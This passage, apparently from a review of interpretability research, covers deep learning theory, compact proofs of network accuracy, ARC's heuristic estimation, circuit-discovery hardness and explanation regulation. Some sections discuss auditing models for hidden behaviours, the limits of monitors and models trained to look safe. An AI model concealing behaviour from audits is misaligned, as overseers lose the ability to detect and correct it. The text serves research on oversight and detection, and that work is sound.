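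One critic argues in the comments below that essay that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would be useful, and would have achieved less if they had pursued only projects likely to be useful within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, though they disagree among themselves about how much. But they expect researchers to do too much of it because it is enjoyable, and suggest reviewing such projects after about two weeks. Lindsey's team, though part of the practical camp, has preferred to explore freely and use a measurable task mainly as a final check.

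How much effort to put into fully understanding a network depends on whether full understanding is achievable. Cammarata thinks it may be far more achievable than the field believed, because researchers can already read a network's own neurons without untangling them first. Tigges and colleagues offer some support, since their descriptions predicted much of how individual neurons behave. Neither shows that such descriptions would help an auditor. Researchers could test this directly by giving descriptions of a model's neurons to AuditBench's investigator and checking whether it finds more hidden behaviours than it does with assisted raw text.

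## What deep learning theory can predict

A theory of deep learning would predict the result of training from the choices engineers make beforehand, such as the architecture and the data. Simon and colleagues want it to cover the course of training, the representations inside the network, the final weights, and performance on new data. Theorists can already make some of these predictions, mostly for simplified networks or for quantities averaged over a whole network. Nobody can yet predict which circuits a large language model will learn.

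### Classical bounds and random labels

Older theory concentrated on performance on new data. A network might memorise its training examples and fail on everything else, so theorists looked for an upper limit on how much worse it could do on new examples. The simplest limit assumes a finite set of possible models, and new examples that come from the same source as the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the set satisfies:

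error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here N is the number of possible models and n is the number of training examples. A larger N weakens the limit because having more models makes it more likely that one fits the examples by luck.

For large networks, this limit is useless. An image classifier with about 1.65 million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 training images, the square root comes to about 19. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out, and theorists call such a bound vacuous. They also have subtler measures of how flexible a set of models is. VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the models can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity measures how well they can fit random labels.

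Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that these measures fail too. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, then trained the same networks again with random labels. These results are for networks without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or altered copies of the training images:

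| Network | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | True | 100% | 50.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | Random | 99.3% | 10.6% |

Inception memorised 50,000 random labels, then did no better than chance on new images. The architecture, the number of weights and the training procedure were the same as with true labels. A bound on the gap between training and test accuracy that depends only on those things must therefore be the same in both cases. It has to be at least 90 points to cover the gap with random labels, so it can't explain why the gap with true labels is only 14 points.

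Weight decay and training on altered images don't explain the difference either. Inception generalised well without them, reaching 85.8% accuracy on new images, and using both raised that only to 89.1%.

### Bounds based on compression

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that theorists already had a suitable framework. Instead of counting all possible models, they can give each one a prior weight before seeing the data, with more weight for models that have short descriptions. The bound then depends on the model that training actually found. Leaving out a small correction, it becomes:

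error on new data ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here C is the size of the compressed network in bits. Suppose a network classifies all 50,000 training images correctly and compresses to 5,000 bits. At 95% confidence, its error on new images is then at most about 19%. Unlike the older measures, this bound distinguishes a network that has learned from one that has memorised random labels. A network that has memorised them has to store them, and 50,000 random choices among ten classes take about 166,000 bits, which pushes the bound above 1.

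It also works on real networks. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who proved that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of weights would misclassify at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 images. Random guessing would misclassify 90%. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives the intuition that such a bound is tight when the learner's inductive bias suits the data.

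Wilson adds that much simpler models behave in the same way. A polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ can fit pure noise, but if training penalises higher powers more heavily, it will fit a straight line to points that lie on one. With this penalty, the polynomial becomes complicated only when the data require it.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, August 2026) argues that appeals to simplicity still do not fully explain generalisation. The classical theorems connect good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole set of models, whereas the newer explanations concern the simplicity of the one model that training selects. A single model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Compression bounds apply to single models, but they are tight only if models that fit the data also have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption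 about the data that itself needs explaining.

Both sides can be right, because they ask different questions. The 16.6% bound holds regardless of why the network could be compressed. But someone first has to train and compress the network, so the bound doesn't predict that training will produce a compressible one. Wilson considers it an open question why larger networks seem to end up with more compressible solutions, and doubts that the answer lies mainly in gradient descent. In experiments that Wilson cites, researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data, and it generalised about as well as a trained one. Simon and colleagues expect the answer to require a close study of training. The experiments don't resolve this disagreement, because random search is far too slow for large networks.

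### A network that theorists can solve exactly

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a theory of deep learning is emerging from work that predicts typical behaviour instead of giving worst-case guarantees. They call it learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that describe motion. Their evidence comes from solvable models, infinitely large networks, simple empirical laws, the theory of training settings, and similarities between different models.

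The best-known solvable model is the deep linear network, which has several layers but no nonlinear function such as ReLU between them. It can compute only what a single linear layer can, but it learns differently from a single layer. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how the network's weights change during training.

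They divided the relationship between inputs and outputs into modes, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs. In data about living things, the strongest mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate fish from birds. Let s* be the strength of a mode in the data and s its strength in the network. In a two-layer network, s is the product of a weight a into the hidden layer and a weight b out of it. The loss for this mode is ½(s* − ab)². If training takes very small steps down the gradient, the weights change at these rates:

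da/dt = b(s* − ab)  db/dt = a(s* − ab)

The product rule then gives the rate for s:

ds/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s* − s)

Suppose the two weights start out equal, or "balanced". They then change at the same rate and stay equal, so a² and b² both equal s:

ds/dt = 2s(s* − s)

A mode therefore grows slowly while s is small, speeds up, and slows again near its target. Integrating from a starting strength s₀ gives the time to reach half of the target:

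t = (1/2s*) × ln((s* − s₀)/s₀)

With s₀ = 0.01, a mode with target 1 takes ½ ln 99, or 2.3 units of time. A mode with target 0.5 takes ln 49, or 3.9. The network learns the stronger pattern first:

| Time | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of mode with target 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Strength of mode with target 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

This order comes from having two layers. In a single-layer network, ds/dt would be s* − s, and both modes would reach half strength at about time 0.7.

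The derivation also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with one another. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula still closely matched linear networks that started from small random weights. It also matched a nonlinear network reasonably well on a task with 32 inputs and 1,000 output features, but they warned that the match probably depends on the task.

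*Neural networks* (2023), a review, notes that deep linear networks reproduce several patterns in how children acquire concepts, such as learning broad distinctions before fine ones. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the analysis of deep linear networks to ReLU networks by calculating how linear modules train.

### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists simplify large networks by calculating what happens as the number of units in each layer grows without limit, much as physicists describe a gas by its pressure and temperature because nobody can follow every molecule. The result depends on how the theorists scale the network's output.

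If the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, each weight in the network barely moves during training, although the many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and its mathematics is simple enough to predict accurately how well the network will do on new data. But the network learns no features, because its internal representations stay almost as they were at the random start. If the final layer's weights instead shrink in proportion to 1/width, the network enters the rich regime, where the other weights have to move much further and the representations adapt to the data.

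The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three units of the smaller network. The loss also fell when they multiplied the output by 30, but the weights hardly moved, so a falling loss does not prove that a network is learning features.

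Many theorists believe that real networks are best understood as approximations to infinite ones, just as a weather model's grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the discretization hypothesis and say that nobody has made it precise or proved it. It would be false if finite size had some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

### Scaling laws and the edge of stability

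The most famous regularities in deep learning came from experiments, not from theory. Within a family of networks, the loss on new data falls as a power of the computing power used in training:

loss ∝ (computing power)^(−α)

Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the number of weights. If α were 0.05, doubling the computing power would lower the loss by about 3%, and multiplying the computing power by ten would lower it by about 11%. Developers can measure α on small models and use it to estimate the loss of a larger one before paying to train it.

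The edge of stability is a regularity in the training process itself. It concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. Suppose the loss along that direction is ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h is the sharpness. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to:

w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

With η = 0.1 and h = 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so training overshoots the minimum but still gets closer to it. With h = 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so training moves further from the minimum. The threshold between the two is h = 2/η, which is 20 here.

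When each step uses the whole training set, sharpness typically climbs to about this line, 2/η, and hovers there without training failing. Theorists can now explain why it stops rising. The loss of a real network isn't exactly quadratic, and the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. In 2025, Cohen and colleagues described the whole path of training as a smooth descent with a penalty on curvature, and their predictions closely matched the behaviour of realistic networks. The theory is less complete for small batches of data, which developers normally use for each step. No one can yet explain why sharpness rises in the first place, except in simple cases such as deep linear networks.

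### Learning rates that transfer and representations that converge

The learning rate η has a large effect on training, and finding a good value by trial and error takes a lot of compute for a large model. In the usual setup, the best value falls as the network gets wider, so the best value for a small model is too high for a wider one. Theorists worked out how the learning rate and the starting weights must change with width for an infinitely wide network to keep learning features. These rules are called the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

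In 2022, Yang and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual setup but stayed nearly constant under μP, so developers can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This is the clearest case in learning mechanics of a theoretical prediction that saves engineers work. However, the theory describes infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use.

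Different networks also resemble each other in ways that might allow one theory to cover many of them. Simon and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In another 2024 study, Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its internal representations resembled those of vision models, even though the vision models had trained on images.

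The evidence on representations is less secure than the evidence on learning rates. Gröger and colleagues found in 2026 that the apparent convergence of networks' representations depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Simon and colleagues accept this and list finding the right measure as an open problem.

### What theorists cannot yet predict

The scaling exponent α is an obvious target for a theory because experimenters can measure it precisely. Theorists have tried to derive it from the number of dimensions along which the data vary, from superposition, and from power laws in the frequency of different skills or facts. Recent work has made some progress, but Simon and colleagues report that no approach can reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, so developers still have to measure them.

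Prediction is difficult partly because nobody has a good theory of natural data. The derivation for linear networks needed only the strength of each mode, but no equally short summary exists for English text. Researchers do know some regularities. For example, word frequencies follow a power law (Zipf's law), and images and sounds show similar statistical patterns at different scales. It's unclear which of these regularities a network relies on. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that some of the simplicity in data may also come from how people classify things and assemble datasets. If so, a theory of data would have to cover how people collect it as well as the world it describes.

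The field also lacks a formal definition of a feature. Theorists agree that a network's activations must change during training for it to learn features, but this condition doesn't determine what any activation means. Simon and colleagues want a definition precise enough to test common assumptions, such as that each feature matters on only a few inputs. They also want to know whether networks minimise some exact measure of complexity. If so, this might explain the sparse features and circuits that interpretability researchers report.

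Finally, no general solvable model is nonlinear in both its inputs and its parameters, as real networks are. Deep linear networks have nonlinear training dynamics but compute only linear functions of their inputs, while lazy networks compute nonlinear functions but stay approximately linear in their parameters during training. Theorists have solved special cases with both kinds of nonlinearity, such as two-layer networks with quadratic units and small networks that do modular arithmetic, but each solution covers only its own case.

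### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, a separate line of research, starts from Bayesian statistics, in which a learner weighs every possible setting of the parameters by how well it explains the data. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory before deep learning became widespread. AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with one of its main proponents, presents it as a statistical theory broad enough to include deep networks.

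Traditional statistics usually assumes that each setting of the parameters gives a different model. Neural networks break this assumption because many settings compute the same function. For example, if the two-weight network from the linear derivation has a target of 0, its loss is proportional to (ab)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. A loss of a² + b² is zero at only one point. If both weights lie between 0 and 1, about 5.6% of settings keep (ab)² below 0.0001, but only 0.008% keep a² + b² below it. Low-loss settings take up far more space under (ab)², so a learner is more likely to land on one.

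The theory measures this with a learning coefficient, λ. A lower λ means that nearly optimal settings take up more space, so λ acts as an effective number of parameters. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner approximately prefers the type of solution with the lowest value of:

nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss per example. Suppose one solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 20, and a more accurate but more complex one has L = 0.09 and λ = 40. With 1,000 examples they score 238 and 366, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With 100,000 examples they score 10,230 and 9,461, and it prefers the complex one. The preference switches at about 20,000 examples. Researchers in this tradition look for similarly abrupt changes during training, and hope to use them to tell when a new structure forms inside a network.

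Singular learning theory is therefore more directly linked to interpretability than most work on learning rates or sharpness. In the recorded talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland proposes using it to relate training data to a model's internal structure, and eventually to choose data that produce the behaviour developers want. The main difficulty is that the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, while developers train networks by gradient descent. A switch that the formula predicts as data increase may occur at a different point in an actual training run, or not at all. Simon and colleagues think researchers in this area are seeking the same kind of theory as they are, with different tools.

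### Arguments over whether a theory is possible

Many researchers doubt that any of this will lead to a theory of the systems people use. Theorists have worked on neural networks for decades, and their solvable models are still tiny compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks have only recently given theorists much to explain, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They also argue that a theory of one part can be useful before there is a theory of the whole, and give learning-rate transfer as an example.

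*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to their paper, argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained things that experimenters already knew, and reports that engineers who work on language models have not found it useful. The review accepts μP as an exception, but says engineers could have found similar rules by experiment or from a simple model of a multilayer linear network. The criticism that theory explained what was already known is fair for scaling laws and the edge of stability, since experiments came first in both cases. The point about the linear model is weaker, because such a model is itself theory. Its success counts against the need for elaborate mathematics, not against theory in general.

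The review's other main complaint is that even if learning mechanics succeeds, it won't identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, which is what an auditor would want to know. Simon and colleagues largely concede this. They compare their project to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and they expect all three to be necessary. On this analogy, learning mechanics could constrain explanations of a particular network but not supply them.

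Other sceptics think theorists are studying the wrong thing. One commenter on the review argues that sophisticated theories of training have explained so little about the best language models that the important complexity must lie in the data. The reviewer answers that a theory of data might prove just as useless, and that the learner must matter too, because a rock exposed to the same data learns nothing. The random-label experiments support the view that both the data and the learner matter. Changing only the labels removed all generalisation. With true labels, Inception did far better on new images than the network with one hidden layer, although both fitted their training images perfectly.

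A more recent objection is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues replied that they expected people working with AI to make the main breakthroughs. Their stronger reply is that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems, even if AI discovers it.

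## How gaps in theory limit evaluation and trust

Anyone who relies on an interpretation has to decide what counts as a right answer, whether the method suits the network, how far test results generalize, and how much reassurance to take from finding no problems. Deep learning theory can't yet help much with these decisions. One response is to test methods so thoroughly that people can rely on them without a theory, as doctors did with many drugs. Another is to replace test scores with mathematical guarantees, but researchers have managed this only for small or untrained networks.

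### What each gap leaves undecided

Without a definition of a feature, an evaluator can't tell whether a method has recovered one. For example, an autoencoder trained on the three-colour layer can learn an extra "yellow" item. If a feature is one of the directions used to build the layer, yellow is a mistake. But it might count as a feature under Elhage and colleagues' definition, since a larger network could well have a neuron for yellow. For a language model, someone choosing between an autoencoder with an extra item like this and one without it can compare them only by indirect scores, some of which are nearly as high when the dictionary directions are random.

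Methods also depend on conditions that nobody can check in advance. They may assume that a network stores information along fixed directions, that few features are active at once, or that a small part of the network produces the behaviour. On the MIB benchmark, for example, linear methods mostly failed to locate the carried 1 in Gemma-2's additions. If theorists could show that a model like Gemma-2 would store any carry along fixed directions, this failure would be good evidence that it adds another way. Without that result, the carry might be present in a form that linear methods miss. Dropping the assumption of linearity doesn't help, because Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can fit the algorithm to any network that adds correctly.

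Evaluators have no rules for interpretation methods like the μP rules that engineers use to transfer learning rates from small models to large ones. The submarine quirk was easy to detect with the logit lens after one kind of training and barely detectable after another. Nobody could have calculated the second result from the first, and nobody can calculate what either result would be in a much larger model.

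The last gap concerns coverage, meaning how much of a network an audit has examined. Suppose one model in ten hides a dangerous behaviour and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 87% of such behaviours, the best rate on AuditBench's easiest models, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden dangerous behaviour from 10% to 1.4%. If it detects only 20%, the chance falls only to 8%. Nobody knows which detection rate is more realistic for a dangerous behaviour in an ordinary model.

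### Drugs and telescopes

Useful inventions often come before the theory that explains them. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines, which came before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes, which engineers developed largely by trial and error. Medicine is a closer comparison because it has a strict system of testing. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Regulators still approve drugs that trials show to be effective, even when nobody knows how they work.

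Galileo's telescope raised a problem more like the one evaluators face. People could check it on Earth by reading a distant inscription through it and then walking up to the inscription to compare, much as researchers check a method on a planted behaviour. In 1610, the scholar Martin Horky accepted that the telescope worked on Earth but complained that it deceived when pointed at the sky. Other astronomers answered this complaint mainly by observing the same moons around Jupiter through their own telescopes.

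The comparison holds where people can observe the outcome they care about. A trial can show that a tool helps auditors find planted behaviours, and a company can count the incidents that its production monitors catch. Neither result shows that the tool's explanations are true, just as decades of successful aspirin treatment didn't reveal how the drug worked.

The comparison with medicine fails for rare or hidden behaviours, because nobody can count the ones that a monitor misses. Human bodies also change very little between a drug trial and a prescription years later, whereas developers replace their models within months. Training can reward a model for looking safe, but a fever doesn't change in response to the thermometer. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one researcher at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, similarly accepts learning from samples about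 the data a model receives, because nature hasn't been optimised to fool us, but doesn't accept it for the model itself. Theory is therefore most needed to extend results to new models and to behaviours that nobody has seen.

### Proving how well a network performs

Testing a network on a sample of inputs doesn't establish how it behaves on the rest. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations of small networks to prove a minimum accuracy across all possible inputs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest.

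The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but every extra number in the list would multiply the work by at least 64. An explanation of the network allows a shorter proof. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

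Because the head takes a weighted average, a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. In the list 50, 12, 30, 20, for example, the 20 has a special role because the network answers from the final position. The network must be right on this list if it is right on every list that includes 50, ends in 20 and contains no other numbers except 12, and also on every such list with 30 in place of 12. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst order for each.

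Still shorter proofs treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume that the most harmful one is present. The table gives averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

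The second proof needs about 4 million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last column shows how many values someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully if the explanation's assumptions were correct. This number measures the explanation's coverage, and larger networks lack such a measure.

These proofs can also be used to score explanations. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was generally tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends scoring any mechanistic explanation this way, using the tightness of the guarantee to measure accuracy and the length of the proof to measure simplicity. An evaluator doesn't have to choose between kinds of ablation, because the proof assigns the worst possible value to everything the explanation leaves out.

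That worst-case assumption is also the main obstacle to using the method on large networks. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects on the output, each equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. If the effects are independent, their total will typically be about 0.6 in either direction, so they will almost never change the result when the right answer leads by 3. But a proof has to allow for all 100 pushing the same way, for a total of 10, so it can't guarantee that the result stays the same. With 10,000 such effects, the typical total is about 6 and the worst case is 1,000.

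Gross and colleagues had this problem even with one attention head. When they simplified each matrix that determines attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. In another proof, a cruder bound on the error in one unimportant part of the network lowered the guarantee from 63% to 0.0003%. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such noise cancels out. A proof also needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to give for "output the largest number" and much harder for "be honest".

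Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) seek a narrower guarantee in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*: that a circuit's output stays close to the whole network's for every input within a small distance of given images. They compared an ordinary search, which checks this only on sampled inputs, with one that uses verification software. Across four image datasets, all of the verified circuits stayed close throughout the region, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of those from the ordinary search did. The verified circuits were only slightly larger. However, finding one on CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second, and current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models.

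### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is developing a less strict alternative called heuristic explanations. In 2022, its researchers proposed making estimates by treating quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to. For the 100 small effects, this would give the typical total of 0.6 rather than the worst case of 10.

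The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* shows why this could matter for rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold together, and each has a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the catastrophe's probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by running the network on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about 3 million. If the conditions always occur together, however, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate that assumes independence, so a good explanation would have to reveal the connection between them.

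ARC doesn't expect people to read these explanations, which could be as large and as hard to follow as the network. Instead, an algorithm would use them to estimate the network's average output. To count as good, an explanation must make this estimate at least as accurate as one made by running the network on random inputs for the same computing time. An explanation could pass the test just by containing the answer, so ARC requires it to work for many randomly chosen questions. Few scores for explanations need neither an answer key nor a human judge, as this one does. But ARC also requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic", a word it hasn't clearly defined.

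*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of networks with random weights without running them on sampled inputs. For example, if a unit's total input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output after a ReLU can be calculated directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The algorithm carries such averages from layer to layer, along with correlations and small departures from the bell curve.

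In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the operations. It did especially well on events so rare that sampling is almost useless for them. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

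However, the algorithm depends on the weights being random. Training creates particular departures from the bell curve that the algorithm doesn't track. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the methods also break down as networks get deeper. In earlier tests on small transformers, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's methods beat simple sampling but lost to the best black-box methods, which don't analyse a network's structure. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director estimates that it has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

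### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even an evaluator with a perfect definition of a good circuit might not be able to find one. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, too many to check one by one. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of the circuit discovery problem are intractable for MLPs, meaning that no efficient algorithm solves every case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. For many of these versions, even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

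Some weaker goals are easy to meet, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is one that works and has at least one component whose removal would break it. A researcher can put the components in any order and test the first half. If that half works, the researcher tries a shorter list, and otherwise a longer one. Each test halves the range of possible lengths, so searching 144 heads takes about eight tests. But the resulting circuit may contain many components it doesn't need.

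Removing components one at a time doesn't solve this. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that combines the outputs of six parts using XOR. One part gives the right answer, and two others give identical outputs that cancel out. A circuit made of these three parts fails if a researcher removes any one of them, but removing both identical parts at once leaves a smaller circuit that works.

These hardness results concern the worst possible network, which can be rare in practice. Hadad and colleagues, for example, rely on software that often quickly solves a problem known to be intractable in general. Training might also produce networks whose circuits are easier to find, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Even so, researchers who report the smallest circuit for a behaviour should explain how they ruled out smaller ones. If they can't, they should claim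 only that the circuit is small.

### Deciding what to trust

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand directly. Rudin reasoned that if an explanation matched a black-box model everywhere, nobody would need the original model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person affected can't tell where. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 100 factors. A model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate.

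Rudin's case is strong for decisions based on tables of meaningful data, where developers can often build a simple model and compare its accuracy directly with a more complex one's. It is much weaker for language models, because nobody has built a readable model that can do the same work. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) adds that researchers later found that many supposedly interpretable designs give unfaithful explanations. Compact proofs suggest a partial answer to Rudin's argument, since an imperfect explanation is safer if researchers can bound its errors. So far, they can do this only for very small networks.

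In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) doubt that anyone will explain large networks component by component. They compare these networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour emerges from many interactions. They think a short explanation is unlikely to capture a terabyte-sized model, and they recommend studying patterns across whole layers instead of individual components. The finding that predicting one token can depend on hundreds of thousands of neurons supports their view. But an auditor may need to understand only one behaviour, which could be much simpler than the whole model. Studying larger patterns doesn't avoid the problems of evaluation either, as the mixed results for steering in AuditBench show.

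Several imperfect kinds of evidence may together justify trust. Barez and colleagues treat evidence from a model's internals and from its behaviour as complementary. Combining them helps less when the methods fail in the same cases. Two audits that each miss 30% of hidden behaviours will together miss 9% if their failures are independent, but still 30% if they always miss the same ones. Every kind of tool failed on AuditBench's hardest models, so evaluators shouldn't assume independence. They can measure the overlap on planted behaviours, but the result may not carry over to ordinary ones.

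EU law requires explanations for some automated decisions but sets no metric for judging those explanations. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a complex formula alone is not enough. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Providers must also declare a system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it, but there is no equivalent rule for its explanations. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone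 them.

Seth and Sankarapu call for standard metrics that are hard to manipulate. Choosing them would be difficult because even two nearly identical deletion tests can rank the same method very differently.
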